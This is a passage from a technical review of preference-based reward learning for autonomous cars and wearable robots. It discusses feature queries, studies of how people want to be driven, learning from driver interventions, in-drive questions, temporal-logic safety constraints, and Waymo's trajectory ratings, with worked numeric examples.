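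The benefit of information gain also disappeared as the number of outcomes grew. At the highest number tested, it needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins think it favored queries in regions with little data, where the candidate rewards differ only because each extrapolates differently. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage. Results for short feature lists may therefore not hold for long ones, even with the same kind of reward.

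The linear reward model stopped improving before its error fell to 10%, while the Gaussian process kept getting better. This gap was partly due to the test, which deliberately used nonlinear rewards. Real wearers' preferences may be closer to linear, and no real person has yet tried the method. The result still shows that better questions can't make up for a reward model that is unable to fit the person's preferences.

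### Feature queries without a fixed list

None of these experiments with flexible rewards asked people which feature mattered, so the advantage that Basu and colleagues found for rich queries remains untested for such rewards. Whether it would carry over depends on the features still having names that people can use in their answers.

The case for feature queries should be stronger when a linear reward has many named features. Naming one of 100 features can carry up to 6.6 bits, compared with 2.8 bits for one of seven. With comparisons alone, it takes many answers to find out which few of the 100 matter. Park and Collins found that leaving out a relevant outcome did much more harm than including an irrelevant one, which is a reason to start with an inclusive list and narrow it with feature answers. However, people would have to find the right name among 100 and may pick the first plausible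 one.

With a Gaussian process, the features have names but no weights, so the usual formula for a feature answer, which relies on |θ_f ΔΦ_f|, no longer applies. A program could instead calculate how much drive A's reward would change if it had drive B's value for that feature, but the result can depend on which drive the program starts from. Suppose the reward is speed multiplied by smoothness, and A scores 2 on both while B scores 1 on both. Giving A the speed of B lowers A's reward by 2, while giving B the speed of A raises B's reward by only 1.

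The answer also generalizes less under a flexible reward. Under a linear reward, "speed" is evidence about a weight that applies on every road, whereas under a flexible one it shows only that speed mattered in the choice between these two drives. Someone who likes going faster at 30 miles an hour may hate it at 80. Similarly, a mini-golf player who answers "the angle" tells the robot very little about where to aim.

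If the features come from a network, the person may have no word for them. Someone who taught a feature with traces can name it because they chose what to teach, but the extra driving feature that Katz and colleagues learned from choices has no name. The robot could show the feature by moving, as Cakmak and Thomaz suggested, but watching it would use up some of the viewing time that feature queries are supposed to save. The method of Hwang and colleagues, which takes reasons in ordinary words, is the closest existing substitute for a feature query with a neural reward, but it still needs to be tested with real people's reasons.

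## Use in driving and robotics

Researchers have tested batch selection, rich queries and hierarchical queries with human drivers, but the drivers watched short clips from a simple simulation. A carmaker's simplest alternative is to record how each owner drives and copy it, without asking any questions, but this works only if owners want the car to drive the way they do.

### How people want to be driven

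Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course in one session, then rode through parts of it as a passenger in a second session. The car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and the student's own. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery, reordering the tasks and smoothing out the wobble in the steering.

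The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using features such as following distance and speed in turns. Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Yet on each task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and 46% to 67% failed to identify the one that actually was. One student said a car had left more room than they would have, but the driving was their own.

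A demonstration would teach the car how the person really drives, but most people want it to drive more like they imagine they do. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person judges the driving as a passenger.

A fixed correction to the demonstrations, such as always adding some following distance, would not solve the problem either. The preference for a more defensive car was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another task, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and they chose styles that were on average more aggressive than their own.

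The evidence is only suggestive. The significance test treated about 60 choices from 15 people as independent, and the simulator did not move, which may have dulled participants' sense of speed. Participants also chose from only four styles, so the study found the best of those rather than each person's ideal style. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) reports that other studies disagree. Some found that people prefer a style like their own, and others that all drivers prefer a more defensive one.

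Some recent work still aims to match people's habits. *Drive My Way* (2026) adapts a driving model to individual drivers, and evaluators could consistently recognise the target driver's habits in the model's driving. This shows that the model can imitate a driver's style, but not that the driver would enjoy being its passenger.

### Learning from interventions

Most personalised driving functions learn by observing the driver rather than by asking for feedback. Schwager and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, observe drivers while the assistance system is in control. The system sets the car's speed from a map of the route. If the driver presses the accelerator or brake, the system treats the planned speed as wrong and changes it for the next trip.

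The program does not copy the intervention directly, because people react late and tend to overcorrect. To allow for the delay, it stretches the intervention backwards along the road. A point at distance d moves to

d′ = d − 0.5 (d_end − d)

where d_end is where the intervention ended. The start can move back by at most three seconds of driving. To allow for the overcorrection, the program averages the driver's speed with the planned speed and smooths the result.

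Suppose the car plans to do 50 km/h and the driver pushes it to 60 between the 100-metre and 140-metre marks. On the next trip, the car starts to speed up at about 80 metres and aims for roughly 55. If the driver again pushes it to 60, the planned speed rises to about 57.5.

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried the system in a simulator, driving the same route several times. They were significantly more satisfied with the adaptive version than with the original and intervened significantly less often. They did not have to answer questions while driving, but the method works only if the driver is paying attention and the car will travel the route again.

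The program learns a speed for each place instead of a weight for each feature. Schwager and colleagues chose this approach because earlier recordings from real roads showed that drivers consistently intervened in a few curves but not in similar ones. A single weight on cornering speed could not represent that pattern. However, what the car learns about one curve does not help it on a road it has never driven.

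### Asking during the drive

A car can also ask a question at the moment the answer matters. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh have the car offer a choice between two immediate actions, such as slowing down or moving into the right-hand lane. Before the drive, the car learns how to behave under many sets of preferences, so it can act on an answer without stopping to retrain.

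Let Q(u) be the total reward that a driver with weights θ can expect if the car takes action u now and drives as well as possible afterwards. The driver's answer follows the usual choice formula, with Q in place of the reward of a finished clip. The car values a question by how much the answer should improve its next action:

value = Σ p̄(a) · max_u E[Q(u) | a] − max_u E[Q(u)]

The sum runs over the two possible answers, and E averages over the car's belief about θ. The car asks the most valuable question only if that question's value exceeds a threshold set by the designer.

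Suppose the car is stuck behind a slow vehicle and assigns equal probability to its own driver being impatient or patient. Overtaking is worth 10 to an impatient driver and 2 to a patient one, while slowing down is worth 4 to an impatient driver and 8 to a patient one. Either action is worth 6 on average. After a reliable answer, the car would choose an action worth 10 or 8, for an average of 9, so the question is worth 3. If staying in lane at the current speed were worth 10 to both kinds of driver, no answer would change what the car did, and the question would be worth nothing.

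(The published formula takes the maximum inside the average, separately for each θ. With that order, every question would have a value of exactly zero. The version above follows the paper's description in words.)

In a study with 22 people, the researchers compared this rule with two others on a simulated highway. Under one, the car asked questions when it was most uncertain about the value of its best action, and under the other, it asked at random times. Participants first stated their preferred speed and lane and which of the two mattered more, then answered the car's questions through a web page.

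| When the car asks | Questions | Repeated questions | Deviation from preferred speed | Time in preferred lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer is valuable | 8.2 | 0 | 7.9% | 56% |
| When the car is uncertain | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 51% |
| At random times | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 47% |

The speed figures cover only participants who cared more about speed, and the lane figures only those who cared more about lane-keeping. The new rule clearly improved speed, but the differences in lane-keeping are small compared with their standard errors of 5 to 10 percentage points.

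Participants rated the new rule significantly higher than random timing on all five survey questions, including how well the car drove. They rated it significantly higher than the uncertainty rule only on asking at important moments. Most of the uncertainty rule's questions repeated the previous question, so forbidding repeats might have removed part of its disadvantage.

The researchers told participants to express consistent preferences, and none of the participants were in a moving car. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an immediate answer, which may be unrealistic in city traffic. They suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead to give the person more time to answer.

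### Preferences within traffic rules

Some drivers would rather roll slowly past a stop sign than come to a full stop. A car that learned this preference accurately would break the law. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore learn preferences only among ways of driving that obey the rules.

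They write each traffic rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. For each rule, a trajectory has a margin m, which is positive if it obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. With two rules that must both hold, the trajectory's score is

score = min(θ₁m₁, θ₂m₂)

where the weights are always positive. Suppose one rule sets a minimum distance from a pedestrian and the other a speed limit. Trajectory A has margins of 3 and 1, and trajectory B has margins of 1 and 3. With weights of 1 and 0.2, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.6. Swapping the weights reverses the scores, so the formula can represent people who prefer either trajectory. (Unlike in a weighted sum, a smaller weight here makes a rule more likely to decide the score.)

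Trajectory C passes very far from the pedestrian, with a margin of 10, but exceeds the speed limit by 1. Its score is −θ₂, which is negative for any positive weight, so it always ranks below A and B. An ordinary weighted sum with both weights set to 0.5 would score C at 4.5 and the other two at 2, because the extra distance would make up for the speeding.

Eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated trajectories in two situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Every trajectory obeyed the rules. On pairs held back for testing, the method predicted 77% of choices at the stop sign and 91% at the crossing. A weighted sum of features with the usual choice formula predicted 76% and 88%, so the safety constraint did not reduce accuracy.

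The researchers then used one participant's answers about the stop sign to test whether each method would rank a lawful trajectory above an unlawful one.

| Method | Trained on lawful pairs only | Also trained on 50 lawful–unlawful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted sum of features | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 31% | 100% |

The first row follows from the formula and needs no test. The other two show what can happen when people see only good behaviour. If every clip stops at the sign, a feature for stopping has a ΔΦ of zero in every pair, and the answers contain no evidence about its weight. The features in this test came mostly from the frequencies in the car's movements, so a better list might have done less badly, but even a perfect one could not make up for the missing comparisons.

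A designer therefore has to show people unlawful behaviour or build the rules into the car. Building them in is safer, but the car could still learn to do something dangerous if a rule is missing or written incorrectly.

Participants in the first study found 50 comparisons tiring. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues kept the temporal logic but chose each question by information gain. With simulated users, this method needed a median of 10 questions in both driving situations, compared with about 25 when questions were chosen at random.

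Eleven people then tried the method in the cabin of a large driving simulator, with the motion switched off. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 lawful trajectories for each of two situations, an overtaking manoeuvre and a pedestrian crossing. Each participant answered at most 12 questions, which took less than 20 minutes per situation. Participants then compared the program's top-ranked trajectory with three others and agreed with its ranking 79% of the time.

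Low confidence in the program's estimate was a useful warning that participants might disagree with its final rankings. The program failed to reach its 99% confidence threshold in four of the 21 sessions, and in three of those, the participant agreed with at most one of the three rankings. Agreement was higher, at 86%, in the other 17 sessions. When confidence is low, a car could keep its default driving style until it has asked more questions. However, one of the three comparisons was against the lowest-ranked trajectory, which should have been fairly easy to get right.

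Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, extend the approach to rankings and demonstrations and replace random sampling of the weights with an exact search. This search is hard because the weights multiply the margins, but taking logarithms turns the products into sums that standard optimisation software can handle. They tested the method on a robot navigation task and real Formula 1 race data.

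### Ratings for training and grading driving models

Many newer driving systems are large neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Their developers usually want one standard of good driving for everyone, so they ask trained raters rather than passengers.

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, has released one such set of ratings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling in front of the car. For each rated recording, a rater finds the moment when the car has to make a decision and picks three five-second trajectories from a small set generated by a model. At least one must be good, and the other two show different and possibly worse decisions.

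Every trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Apart from extra deductions for combined faults, this is

rating = 10 − 2 × (major faults) − 1 × (minor faults)

which is a weighted sum of features with weights that Waymo has set by hand. The raters decide which faults are present, but not how much each one matters. A feature query works the other way round and asks only what mattered.

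Xu and colleagues grade a new driving model by comparing its planned path with the three rated trajectories. A path that stays within a set distance of a rated trajectory gets that trajectory's rating, and the score falls quickly beyond that distance. At normal road speeds, a path can be up to 1 metre to the side after three seconds without losing points. If it is 1.2 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10, its score at that moment falls to 6.3. The overall score is never lower than 4, so a path that closely follows a trajectory rated 2 gets the same score as one unlike any of the three.

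The scores can also serve as a training reward. Poutine, which trained on them, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which trained to stay close to the recorded drive, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues say reinforcement learning helped the two models by different amounts mostly because their rewards differed. But the models also learned from different datasets, and Poutine was evaluated on the same measure it had trained on.

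Other developers train on pairs of trajectories. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of making these pairs. Some combine safety rules with similarity to human driving, some have a vision-language model pick the better trajectory, and others use the moments when an expert took over from the car. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward function and trains the driving model to make preferred trajectories more likely than rejected ones. This saves a step but leaves no reward weights for an engineer to inspect. Yang and colleagues warn that pairs without a real trade-off may improve the model very little.

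Human judgement can be a small part of the process. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a model to pick the better of two trajectories. GPT-5 labelled the ambiguous cases in its training data, in which people sometimes favour cautious driving and sometimes don't. A person's answer would be most useful in those cases. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) relies more on people. Experts ranked groups of driving videos, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs, keeping 1,429 after removing duplicates.

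Some studies of individual comfort use no human participants. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests its controller on three simulated passengers with different preferences, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. One trades speed against acceleration and sickness through a weighted sum, while another reacts sharply once sickness passes a threshold. Sickness builds up over a journey, so passengers who compared five-second clips could not report it.

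None of these driving systems uses feature queries, and Yang and colleagues do not list them among the sources of preference pairs. Nothing in this work indicates that anyone has deployed feature queries in a car or robot, though a company could be using them without publishing it. The closest equivalent on real roads is in an earlier study that Schwager and colleagues describe, in which drivers explained why they had overridden the speed control. One said they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly. The researchers used such explanations to understand the overrides, but the adaptive program learns only from the pedals and the speed setting.

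### Real robots and robots that people wear

People have judged real motion more often with robot arms than with cars. In the earlier Fetch studies, participants compared the movements of a physical arm, trained it to reach around a block, or rated its mini-golf shots. Myers and colleagues also had a real Fetch arm push a cup to a goal, but a program rather than a person answered its questions, and they used only starting positions from which the method had already succeeded in simulation. Their test shows that the learned movements work on hardware, but it provides no evidence about how well people can answer questions during a task.

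Comparisons are harder to arrange with a wearable robot, because the wearer has to feel both options. Bıyık's thesis lists lower-body exoskeletons, cars and home robots as applications of preference-based learning. One of its methods combines comparisons with ordinal feedback, which, like a rating, lets a wearer report that two ways of walking are both unpleasant.

Time is also a limit. Park and Collins assume two minutes per setting for their simulated exoskeleton wearers, so 12 questions with two new settings each would take 48 minutes of walking. Their method compares each new setting with the previous one, which would cut the time to 26 minutes.

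The safety problem is also more serious on hardware. Waymo's raters can score a near-collision without anyone being in danger, because the unsafe trajectory is only drawn over a recording. The designer of an exoskeleton cannot ask its wearer to compare a stable step with a fall. Dangerous settings have to be ruled out before the first question, so, as in the stop-sign test, the wearer's answers will contain no direct evidence about the behaviour that matters most to avoid.
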